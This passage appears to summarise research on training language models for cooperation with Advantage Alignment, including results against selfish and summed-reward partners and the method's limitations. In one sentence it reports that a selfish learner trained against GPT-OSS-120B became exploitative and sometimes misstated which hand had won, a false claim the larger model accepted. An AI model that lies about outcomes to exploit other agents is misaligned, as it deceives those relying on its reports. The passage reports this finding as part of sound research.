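Models trained this way earned nearly as much against selfish partners as selfish models did, and much more with one another. But they took more than an equal share from the models trained on the summed reward. When Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish learner against a fixed Advantage Alignment model, the learner learned to cooperate. The same kind of learner became exploitative when trained against a fixed GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. It sometimes misstated which hand had won, and the larger model accepted the claim.

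Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs still ended in greedy play. The successful runs all used Qwen 2.5 models, and when the researchers tried the same settings on Olmo 3, its outputs became malformed. Training also requires the partner's advantages, although the finished model plays without them. The summed reward was fixed in advance, so these experiments test a team reward on language models but not a learned reward function.
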